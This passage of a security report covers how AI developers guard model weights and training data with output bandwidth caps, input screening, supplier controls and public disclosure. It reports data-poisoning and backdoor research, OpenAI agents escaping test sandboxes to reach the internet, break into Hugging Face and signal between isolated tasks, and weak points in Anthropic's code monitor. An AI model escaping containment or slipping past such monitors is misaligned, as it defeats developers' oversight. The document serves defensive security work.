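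A hardware cap is a link that physically can't carry more than the limit. RAND suggests cables with limited bandwidth, but ordinary network equipment is far too fast. Even 10 Mbit/s, the slowest common Ethernet speed, would carry 39 TB a year, nearly 800 times the 50 GB in the example. The developer would need a deliberately slow connection, such as a serial link whose transmitter is fixed at 9,600 bits a second, which can carry at most 38 GB a year. RAND's SL4 also requires every outside connection to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code, and that hardware could also count the data passing through it.

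Overriding a hardware cap requires entering the building and replacing a part, so a stolen password is not enough. Guards, cameras and the second person in the room may stop anyone who tries.

A fixed link is inflexible because it can't carry over unused capacity. At 50 GB a year, the 100 MB file would take 17.5 hours to send even if the link had been idle all week. The 3 MB table of test scores from the earlier air-gap example would take about half an hour. It probably makes sense to use both a fixed link and a gateway, with the link's hardware setting the outer limit and the gateway dividing that capacity among staff and raising alerts.

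A cap on outgoing data can also slow incoming data, because the confirmations a server sends back count as output. If a server confirmed every second packet of a 10 TB training set, the confirmations would total roughly 140 GB, almost three years of a 50 GB annual allowance. Bringing the data in through a data diode avoids this.

### RAND's figures for a 1 TB model

The table applies RAND's suggested limits to a model that takes up 1 TB. The last column uses RAND's tenfold discount for effective size.

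| Limit | Output a year | Average rate | Time to send 1 TB | Time to send 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: under 1% of the weights a year | 10 GB | 2.5 kbit/s | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL3 example: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.89 kbit/s | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3 example: 50 people with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 152 kbit/s | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 13 kbit/s | 20 years | 2 years |
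| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 152 kbit/s | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL3 limits apply to researchers who run their own code next to the weights. RAND's two examples differ by a factor of about 170. The hourly limit stays well within 1% a year, but the monthly quotas add up to 60%. Even one researcher with a quota of 1 GB a month could take out 12 GB a year, slightly more than the 1% guideline allows for the whole team.

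The quotas are still strong protection against a single dishonest employee, who would need more than eight years to take out 100 GB. They are much weaker against an intruder who controls all 50 accounts. RAND argues that even several researchers using their full quotas would take long enough to make the theft less feasible or less useful. That is reasonable if the theft takes 20 months, but doubtful for the roughly two months an intruder with all 50 accounts would need.

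RAND justifies its limit of 400 KB an hour by noting that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits a second. But 100 bits a second is only 45 KB an hour, about a ninth of the limit. RAND may have confused bits with bytes, since 100 bytes a second is 360 KB an hour, or it may have left room for charts and other files that people don't read word by word.

RAND's tenfold discount lowers the 1% guideline for a 1 TB model from 10 GB to 1 GB a year, so even the hourly limit is too high. That limit would meet the guideline only for a model of at least 3.5 TB.

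SL4 allows a larger percentage than SL3, but its cap covers the combined output of all network connections and must be implemented in hardware. The SL3 cap covers one of several ways to work with the weights. RAND gives 5% as an example and calls for more research on the threshold.

The SL5 ceiling is fixed at 50 GB a month, whatever the size of the model. It comes to 600 GB a year, which is 5% or less of the model's size only for models of 12 TB or more. For Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, it is 38%. Since SL5 includes all the controls of SL4, the 5% limit presumably still applies to any network connection, and the monthly ceiling covers all transfers combined, including discs and paper. RAND wants transfers out to be rare, so the ceiling is more a last-resort limit than a normal allowance, but a developer with a 1 TB model should set it much lower.

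### Anthropic's controls on outgoing data

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer that limits outgoing data to protect model weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of a set of more than 100 new security controls. It said that many of the others followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations, while the bandwidth controls were more specific to protecting model weights.

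The company did not publish its limits. It wrote that "over time" it expected to make them low enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to take the weights out before being detected. If monitoring picks up unusual use of bandwidth, security systems can block the traffic. This is a less demanding aim than making theft slow even when nobody notices, and it allows a higher cap:

highest safe cap = effective size ÷ time needed to notice and stop the theft

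The document thefts described earlier suggest how long detection can take. xAI says it took 17 days to find its engineer's alleged copying. A developer that could reliably stop a theft in that time could protect an effective size of 100 GB with a cap of just under 5.9 GB a day, or about 2.1 TB a year. That is more than 40 times what SL4 would allow for a 1 TB model. Google took about 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. With detection that slow, the cap would have to be below 63 GB a year, close to the SL4 figure. A developer that relies on detection should therefore measure how long its own team takes, for example by staging thefts without warning the people who read the alerts.

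Anthropic also reported that it had to find out how data were leaving its internal systems before it could limit the flow, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls among its next steps. Exceptions matter particularly for a cap, because one exempted server can send out more than all the others together.

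The newer documents show that the limits are still in use but not how strict they are. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put them first in a list of ten notable controls. It said they make stealing multi-terabyte weights more time-consuming and easier to detect, but did not claim that they prevent theft. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says that the company's August report again includes the limits among ten listed controls, but that the public version omits caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the limits have a known gap. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the limit would tell a thief how slowly to work.

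In 2025 Anthropic described the caps as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans, describes a project to build a small prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks and limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from May to September and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much isolation reduced productivity, though it had not focused on the physical security to match. It now plans to run trained models in isolated environments "in the near future", but has not said what output limits will apply.

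### The cap in the draft SL5 Standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts its limit on outgoing data in control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", from NIST's SP 800-53. NIST's text requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at intervals it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on all network traffic leaving a weight enclave, which is meant to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the attempt.

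The draft gives no figure like RAND's 5%. Each developer must set its own limit, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the data would take longer than a thief would accept. Thiergart and colleagues list the choice of thresholds as an open question. Until they settle it, two developers could both follow the control with caps that differ a hundredfold.

The control also depends on the protected models being much larger than the outputs that need to leave, an assumption the draft states openly. If that isn't true, the developer needs other controls. The assumption is least secure when AI models do most of a developer's research, which is the situation the standard is mainly designed for. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model work inside an enclave and each writes 100 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. Together they would produce 126 TB of text a year,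 about 2,500 times what a 5% cap allows for a 1 TB model.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest several ways to keep outputs small. The sizes in the table are illustrations.

| Method | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep data-hungry systems inside the enclave | Analyse a model's internal activity there and send out a chart | 1 GB | 1 MB |
| Remove the model's written reasoning | Keep 1,000 tokens of answer and drop 9,000 of reasoning | 40 KB | 4 KB |
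| Combine results | Send average scores in place of 10,000 test answers | 40 MB | 1 KB |
| Send a plan | Let less capable models outside write the code for an experiment | 1 MB | 10 KB |

Even with nine tenths of the text removed, the research example would still send out 12.6 TB a year, 250 times the limit. Most of the work would have to stay in the enclave or leave as summaries and short plans.

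These ways of sending less data out have drawbacks. If reasoning never leaves the enclave, the staff or software that check it for signs of misbehaviour have to work inside. A less capable model may also carry out a plan badly. If the developer limited incoming data too, the model that wrote the plan would receive only a summary of what went wrong.

Permitted outputs can carry hidden data, so the draft also calls for monitoring to detect it. Developers should track bandwidth use and watch for changes in traffic patterns as well. If this monitoring misses something, the hardware cap limits how much data can leave.

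### Why RAND's experts disagreed

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought output caps would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly interfere with legitimate work. Others thought caps would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. RAND doesn't give either side's reasons or say how many experts held each view.

Part of the disagreement about how much these limits would hinder work may come from people thinking of different kinds of work. A monthly quota of 1 GB allows about 170 million words of text, more than anyone could read in a month. But a researcher who studies how a model works internally may want to copy out the numbers it calculates for each token. In a model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers, that is 2 MB per token, so 500 tokens, less than a page of text, would use up the quota. This researcher would have to do the analysis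 where the weights are kept, with tools approved and installed there.

Staff may also use up a quota by accident, for instance when a program saves too many log files. RAND mentions this risk and expects developers to need tools for sending data more efficiently. Under a hardware cap, nobody can quickly grant an exception if the log files have used up the quota needed for an urgent result.

The arithmetic supports the case for a cap as long as all outgoing data pass through it. A thief cannot send 1 TB through a 13 kbit/s link in a month. An engineer can also check a slow link far more easily than a program that tries to recognise suspicious files. The sceptics have a stronger case in practice, because a company has many connections and some have to be fast.

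Caps on outgoing data seem well justified for systems that train models or let researchers run arbitrary code on the weights, provided the analysis tools are inside those systems. They can't offer the same benefit for a popular public service.

### Services with millions of users

A chatbot that sends 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million people would send out 600 GB a day, at six bytes a word. It would use up a year's allowance under SL4 in two hours and send out the equivalent of a 1 TB model in 40 hours. Compressing the text would help, but not nearly enough. At the reading speed RAND uses, 100 bits a second, a 13 kbit/s link could serve about 127 people reading at once.

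SL3 avoids this problem because its 1% cap doesn't apply to the certified functions that serve customers. The SL4 wording covers every network connection, and RAND doesn't explain how a large public service could comply. RAND does allow a developer to have several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. If each setup had its own allowance of 50 GB a year, the chatbot would need more than 4,000 of them. But a thief who controlled 20 setups could steal the whole model within a year by taking a different twentieth from each. For research systems, where the total output is small, the developer should set a single allowance shared by all copies of a model.

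A public service can instead limit each customer. At SL3, RAND calls for limits on how fast a single account can use the model, and it estimates that stealing all the weights at 100 tokens a second would probably take months. At that rate and four bytes per token, one account would need about 79 years to receive 1 TB. A thief with 1,000 accounts would need 29 days, so RAND also calls for software that looks for unusual patterns across all users at a given time. These limits help, but they depend on recognising that the accounts belong together, whereas a fixed cap on the whole system would not.

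### Small models and forgotten connections

A percentage cap is too tight to be practical for small models. For a 13.5 GB model, an annual cap of 5% allows 675 MB a year, or 171 bits a second, which isn't enough for two people to read its answers at the same time. If the developer keeps the small model in an enclave with a cap designed for a 1 TB model, the whole file can leave in 99 days. A developer should therefore base an enclave's cap on the smallest model it needs to protect there, or move that model elsewhere.

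A cap also protects only the connections it covers. The 1 TB model that would take 20 years to leave under SL4 could leave through a forgotten 1 Gbit/s link in two and a quarter hours, or be copied onto a fast portable drive in 17 minutes. The links most likely to be forgotten are backup connections, the management network staff use to restart servers, and temporary cables left over from the cluster's construction.

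Staff can look for links that bypass the gateway by comparing the network plan with the cables in the room, and by adding up the data that each server has sent. If the servers report sending 80 GB in a month and the gateway counted 4 GB leaving the enclave, staff have to account for the other 76 GB, most of which will usually be traffic between the servers. An intruder can falsify the figures on a server, so the count should come from the network switches. The trial exfiltrations that RAND requires at SL4 should test every cable that leaves the room, including those thought to be unused.

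## Why training data is harder to confine

An output cap protects model weights because they are large and seldom have to leave. Training data are usually far larger, but the parts most worth stealing are small, and new data must constantly come in.

| | Model weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.56 TB for Kimi K3 | Tens to hundreds of terabytes of text, petabytes of video |
| Copies | A few, which the developer can list | Many versions inside the company, more at suppliers |
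| People | At most 20 may make a full copy under RAND's SL3 | Engineers, researchers, suppliers and their contractors |
| Public sources | None, for a closed model | Most of the text in early training, little of the expert-written material |
| Value of a part | Unclear for 1% of the weights | Very high for some parts, almost nothing for others |

Each stage of preparation makes a new copy of the data. A single delivery may exist as the supplier's original, the upload in a shared folder, the developer's raw copy, the cleaned and filtered versions made from it, and backups of all of these. A very large number of people can also be involved. Mercor (2026), a company that recruits specialists to write and check training data, has nearly five million registered experts, though only some will have worked on any one project.

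### Large collections with small valuable parts

FineWeb, a collection of web text that Hugging Face released in 2024, contained 15 trillion tokens and took up 44 TB. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, or roughly 144 TB at four bytes per token. Pictures and video take up more space. LAION-5B, a public list of images from 2022, has 5.85 billion entries, and the images would fill 585 TB at an average of 100 KB each. NVIDIA gathered about 20 million hours of raw video for the Cosmos models it announced in 2025. At 1 GB an hour, that is 20 petabytes (PB), or 20,000 TB.

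| Collection | Approximate size | Time to copy at 1 GB/s | 245 TB drives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb text | 44 TB | 12 hours | 1 |
| Qwen3 text | 144 TB | 40 hours | 1 |
| LAION-5B images | 585 TB | 7 days | 3 |
| Cosmos raw video | 20 PB | 7½ months | 82 |

Size therefore protects a large video collection quite well, since someone would have to carry out 82 of the largest server drives to steal it, but it protects text much less because the text fits on one drive.

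Much of this material isn't worth stealing, because a thief can download FineWeb for free and collect other public pages directly. The thief lacks only the developer's choice of which pages to keep. A list recording that choice with one bit per page (1 for keep, 0 for discard) would take up 12.5 GB for 100 billion pages. A thief who already has the same public pages may therefore need to copy only a tiny fraction of a filtered web collection's stored size.

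Other valuable parts are just as small. The amounts in the next table are assumptions, chosen to show the scale.

| Part | Assumed amount | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written examples | 100,000 at 10 KB | 1 GB |
| Training tasks, with programs that check the answers | 50,000 at 1 MB | 50 GB |
| Filtering recipe | Code and settings | 10 MB |
| Customer records | 10 million conversations at 5 KB | 50 GB |

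All four would fit on a 128 GB memory card. If experts charged $100 an example, a gigabyte of examples would have cost $10 million. Under an output cap of 50 GB a year, designed for a 1 TB model, those examples could leave in about a week and the filtering recipe in under two hours.

The recipe can leak even if no one copies a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal research know-how, and the people they consulted rated human routes, including staff who talk too freely at conferences or social events, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. They give know-how its own five security levels, in addition to those for weights. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how, so a high level for weights is little evidence of how well the company guards its filtering recipes.

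Customer records differ from the other three because their loss harms people outside the company. A developer can replace a stolen set of programming tasks with new ones, but it can't make a customer's conversation private again.

### Checking what comes in

A developer can keep weights on an isolated network for months without sending them anywhere, but must keep bringing in new web pages, new tasks and corrected examples during that time. Checking this data is harder than transferring it, since bringing in 144 TB over 90 days takes an average of only about 150 Mbit/s, which a data diode can easily handle.

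Besides malicious programs, another danger is data poisoning, in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A malware scanner won't detect this, because a poisoned example may look like ordinary text.

The staging and screening that Thiergart and colleagues require for all outside data in the draft SL5 Standard are meant to cover both dangers. For a supplier's delivery of 200,000 programming tasks, the process would work roughly like this:

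1. **Staging.** The delivery waits in the separate staging area. The transfer mechanism enforces the screening, so nobody can skip it to meet a deadline.
2. **Automated screening.** Software looks for poisoned examples, text that tries to talk a model out of its restrictions, and other inputs built to mislead it. The developer decides how suspicious an item must look before the software stops it, with stricter settings for training data and infrastructure code.
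3. **Quarantine.** The software holds back anything it flags, can't process or can't classify. At a rate of 0.5%, that would be 1,000 tasks.
4. **Human review.** People clear or reject all 1,000 or a sample, and look for new kinds of attack that the software has not yet learned to recognise.
5. **Release.** Tasks that have passed screening or review move to the internal systems.

The screening applies to everything a model might take in, including test questions, configuration files, images, audio and video. Code needs particular care because an attacker may write it to fool the AI system that reviews code for the developer.

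The draft is inconsistent about how much people must read. Its overview requires both automated detection and human review before any outside data leaves staging, but the detailed control requires human review only for quarantined items. In the example, people would review 200,000 tasks under the first reading and 1,000 under the second. Only the second is practical for web text. If documents average 1,000 tokens, Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens amount to 36 billion documents. Even if the software flagged only one in 10,000, reading those at a minute each would take 60,000 hours, or about a year's work for 35 people.

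Thiergart and colleagues admit that the second step doesn't yet work well enough, so a developer could follow the procedure exactly and still train on poisoned data. They call the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and ask developers to invest in research on better ones. The draft's main open questions include whether reliable detection is possible at all.

### A few hundred documents

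A poisoning attack can succeed with very few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally, but with 100 the attack failed. The attack worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

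For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about 1.7 MB of text. A limit on the volume of incoming data would not stop so little text, and random checks would probably miss it. If 250 poisoned documents got past the screening and into a collection of 36 billion, a random sample of a million documents would have a 0.7% chance of including one.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, and the number of poisoned documents needed could be different for a frontier model, since Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar effect, though it may not remove such an effect completely. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that the effects of poison placed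 only in the early training data survived later training on clean data, and that ordinary tests of ability did not reveal them.

Since inspection is unreliable, the source of the data matters a great deal. In May 2025, US agencies and their foreign partners published guidance on securing AI data, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, which is gradual change in the data a system receives. The first of the guidance's ten steps is to check the sources. After an incident, a record of where every document came from also helps the developer find which models trained on a bad supplier's data, though it may still have to retrain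 them.

### Deliveries from suppliers

Data suppliers can deliver on a drive, through shared cloud storage, or by having contractors type directly into a website. Drives make sense for images and video, since 100 TB would take more than nine days over a 1 Gbit/s link. But a supplier's drive has been in places the developer doesn't control, so only a transfer station should read it. If the supplier separately sends a list of file hashes, the developer can check whether anyone altered the files on the way, but not whether they were clean when they left. After the transfer, the developer should destroy the drive and pay for it instead of sending it back.

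The main risk with shared storage is a link that opens more than its owner intended. According to Microsoft (2023), an employee contributing to open-source AI models posted a link to an internal storage account on the public code-hosting site GitHub. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) explains that the link contained an access token that opened the entire account instead of specific files. This exposed 38 TB of backups from two employees, including passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages.

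The security company Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft closed the link two days later. Redmondmag dates the link to October 2021, while other accounts put the exposure at about three years. Even the shorter period is over 20 months, whereas copying all 38 TB over a 1 Gbit/s connection would have taken three and a half days. According to TechTarget, Microsoft told customers that the link had exposed none of their data and put no other internal services at risk.

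The link gave visitors full control, so they could also have deleted or overwritten files, according to GitGuardian's *Microsoft AI involuntarily exposed a secret giving access to 38TB*. In a folder of training data, an outsider with that access could replace clean examples with poisoned ones after the developer had checked them. A supplier needs permission only to add files to its own folder, and its link should expire after the delivery.

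Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, which also prepares training data, had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI online where anyone with the link could open them. Some were marked confidential. Many were instructions to contractors, which can reveal what a developer is trying to improve.

Three months later, Scale AI sued its rival Mercor and a former manager, Eugene Ling. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports that the suit accuses Ling of downloading more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale AI's claim that Mercor's lawyer "conceded" the files were still in the drive. The documents mostly concerned customers and strategy, so the case is better evidence about personal accounts than about the theft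 of training data.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, lost data in March 2026. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. The malicious code was gone within hours of its discovery, but programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

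Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to people whose details were taken, states that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as 4 TB, including source code and database records. Nobody has confirmed the figure, but it is feasible, because sending 4 TB in six days takes about 62 Mbit/s, which many home connections can reach.

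Accounts differ on how much of this belonged to AI developers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach might have revealed how leading models are trained, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. After its own investigation, Mercor called the impact on customers "very limited", because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Mercor also wrote that all frontier labs had increased their work with the company. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta decided to end its work with Mercor, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

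According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), at least seven lawsuits followed the breach, with allegations that it exposed contractors' personal data, including recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims. If it did keep such screenshots, its monitoring may have created another copy of the training material, because a screenshot can show the task a contractor was writing.

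Mercor's explanation for the limited damage suggests having contractors work in a remote workspace that the developer runs, so that the finished examples never have to be on the supplier's servers or the contractor's laptop. This doesn't stop a contractor from photographing the screen, remembering a good task, or deliberately writing bad examples. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible source of poisoned data for the later stages of training, though they note that researchers have studied this route less.

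### Which controls carry over from weights

| Control | Model weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Approved drives and secure disposal | Work well | Work inside the company; suppliers must agree to them by contract |
| Output cap | Strong for a large model | Slows theft of the whole collection, not of its valuable parts |
| Use without a readable copy | Suits most work | Limited, because people have to read examples to write and check them |
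| Very few people with access | Feasible | Feasible for one part at a time |
| Isolated network | Needs few deliveries | Needs constant bulk deliveries, with screening |
| Malware scans | Catch some malicious code on its way to the servers | Miss poisoned text |

For training data, permission to write matters as much as permission to read. An employee who can add files to a training set could slip in 250 documents without copying any data out. Two people should therefore approve every addition, as RAND requires for changes to sensitive code. The developer can also record a hash of each file when it leaves screening and have the training software reject any file that no longer matches.

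Dividing the data partly makes up for the limits of the output cap. Each supplier should see only its own project, and people who prepare web text don't need customer records. A developer can also add a few invented examples to the material it sends out, using different ones for each supplier. If one turns up in a competitor's product or on a leak site, the developer knows which supplier's copy leaked, although by then it is too late to get the data back.

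Contracts can also reduce the number of copies. If a supplier deletes finished work 30 days after delivery, a breach could expose about a month of that work rather than several years' worth.

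## What developers report and what the law requires

Outsiders who want to know how well a developer guards its models depend mostly on what it chooses to publish and, to a small but growing extent, on what the law requires it to disclose. They can't set terms and check compliance, as a developer can when it writes a deletion date into a supplier's contract.

### Two companies' lists of controls

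Anthropic lists ten notable controls in its February 2026 risk report. OpenAI gives a shorter list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's safety plan under Californian law and as a public summary for the European Union. The table compares the two lists, except that OpenAI's entry on isolation comes from its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An empty cell means the company discloses nothing on that point in these lists.

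| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Removable media | | |
| Device approval | Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights | |
| Isolation | Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | No live internet access during frontier training |
| Outgoing data | Rate limits of undisclosed size; a block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter | Restricted by default for running models; rate limits on access to unreleased weights |
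| Access to weights | A second employee must approve each request | Several people must approve |
| Physical security | | Access controls and inspections where the weights are hosted |

These companies may restrict who can plug a drive into their servers even though the top row is empty. OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls.

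Some of Anthropic's ten measures would help against drives anyway. Staff computers run only software that the company has approved in advance, which blocks malicious programs, including any that arrive on a drive, but doesn't stop someone from copying files to one. Device approval, as Anthropic describes it, covers the computer that logs in, not what someone attaches to it. Anthropic also requires hardware security keys for logging in. Many of these plug into a USB port, so a company that uses them can't simply glue the ports on its laptops shut.

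Anthropic lists physical attacks among the six categories of attack it plans for, yet none of the ten controls covers a room, a rack or a port. One possible reason is that much of its computing takes place in data centres run by cloud companies, which control physical access.

Other developers have published goals that are hard to translate into rules about drives. The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection in line with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do, with SL4 for one that could automate AI research. In February 2025, Meta promised to let only a small number of experts access a highly dangerous model and to prevent its theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI, now part of SpaceX, wrote in August 2025 that its security could keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information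 about its models.

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so it doesn't need to keep them secret after release. It still has reasons to guard a model before release and to keep malicious code and poisoned data out of future models.

### Training without live internet access

OpenAI isolates its research systems mainly because its own models got out of a test environment in July 2026. They used a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then restructured the systems so that sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

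The change took more than one attempt. OpenAI at first kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It also set AI agents to attack its training environments, and they found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost all of these services. In September the company paused training after an agent in a supposedly internet-free environment reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, also describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines and agents that communicated between tasks meant to be isolated.

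This is unusually good public evidence about forgotten connections. No one intended the logging service to be a way out of the cluster, and OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to find the flaws. A thief who had taken over a server inside the cluster could have used the same routes.

The isolation covers training and testing but not the models that answer customers, and network barriers do not control the drives that technicians carry. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* mentions a dedicated insider-risk programme and controls on outgoing data but gives no details of either.

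### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections its models need as they become more capable. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had contained lists of required controls, which Anthropic said it had found "overly rigid".

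Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, combines industry-wide recommendations with a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February version, Zvi notes that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic did not commit to meeting that standard if others don't, and Zvi reads the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

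What Anthropic applies to its own strongest models is ASL-3, one of the policy's AI Safety Levels. The aim is to have the weights "highly protected against most attackers". In the February report, Anthropic excludes three groups from this aim:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state
- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access, as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request time-limited access. A technician who comes to replace a failed part would seem to fit this definition, however little they know about AI. Anthropic therefore makes no commitment under ASL-3 to protect against some of the people for whom controls on ports and drives matter most.

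Despite its similar name, Anthropic's ASL-3 covers less than RAND's SL3 does on insiders, because it excludes those who can get near the weights. Anthropic acknowledges this and says that defending against them would require more investment in security than it has made so far.

### Are data-centre staff insiders?

Anthropic's definition led to a public dispute in November 2025, when the company announced that Microsoft would also host its models. An outside critic argued that Anthropic was already breaking its policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Copies of the weights were running in the data centres of Amazon and Google, which, like Microsoft, compete with Anthropic. The critic reasoned that an espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could alter the access records, get to a server that held the weights and extract them.

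The critic put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%. The critic mainly complained that a policy should mean what it appears to mean.

An Anthropic security executive replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the models ran, including the cloud, and that the company had made no exceptions. The executive would not discuss particular partners. But another Anthropic employee said the scenario was outside the policy because the May 2025 version excluded sophisticated insiders, and people with access at a partner company counted as insiders. For models of that ability, the employee was mostly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, not about Microsoft.

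The critic objected that this reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, where a reader of the policy would expect 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. The two turned out to be using different definitions of "sophisticated insiders". The employee had taken the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, whereas the policy referred to access to the systems that process them. The employee didn't know why the policy used that wording and offered to press for a clearer version.

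The wording matters for people like a cloud company's repair technician, who can open the server but isn't authorized to read the data on it. Under the written definition, the technician is probably a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 doesn't apply. Under the employee's definition, ASL-3 does apply, and the server has to withstand someone with tools and unsupervised access to it.

They also disagreed about whether servers can withstand that. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which are designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access have often defeated such protections. The critic also believed that most data centres did not yet meet the requirements for secure hardware that Anthropic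 had set out in a paper.

The February 2026 report still does not state whether a partner's employees count as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic again lists corporate espionage among the threats it covers and defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems. Clarifying this in a sentence would help readers without giving a thief useful information.

OpenAI has been more explicit about the data centres it plans with governments under its OpenAI for Countries programme. It says that no person or organisation will get access to its systems or models without its direct approval. This rule can't replace physical controls, but it does cover the site owner's staff.

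### What disclosure can prove

When a company publishes a control, outsiders can hold the company to it, but they don't learn how many servers the control covers or what happened the last time somebody tried to get past it.

Anthropic has published such figures for a different safeguard, the monitoring of its Claude models when they write code for staff. According to the February report, an AI supervisor checks at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 staged attacks and flags about 10,000 items a week. Software filters and summarises these items, then a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic also admits that human approval of the model's commands appears weak even against simple tricks, because staff have grown used to harmless requests.

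Readers can judge that safeguard and its weak points, but the report's appendix on weight security has no comparable figures. For public safety reasons, Anthropic removed a passage about two-person approval. A developer could keep its output cap secret and still publish the share of weight-holding servers with blocked ports, the number of simulated thefts in a year, and the median time staff took to notice them.

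When evidence must stay secret, the usual solution is to let an outsider see it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to reviewers who publish their conclusions. How much a review can prove depends on what the reviewers saw and were free to write.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part of Anthropic's August 2026 report that covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers wrote it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither.

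Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

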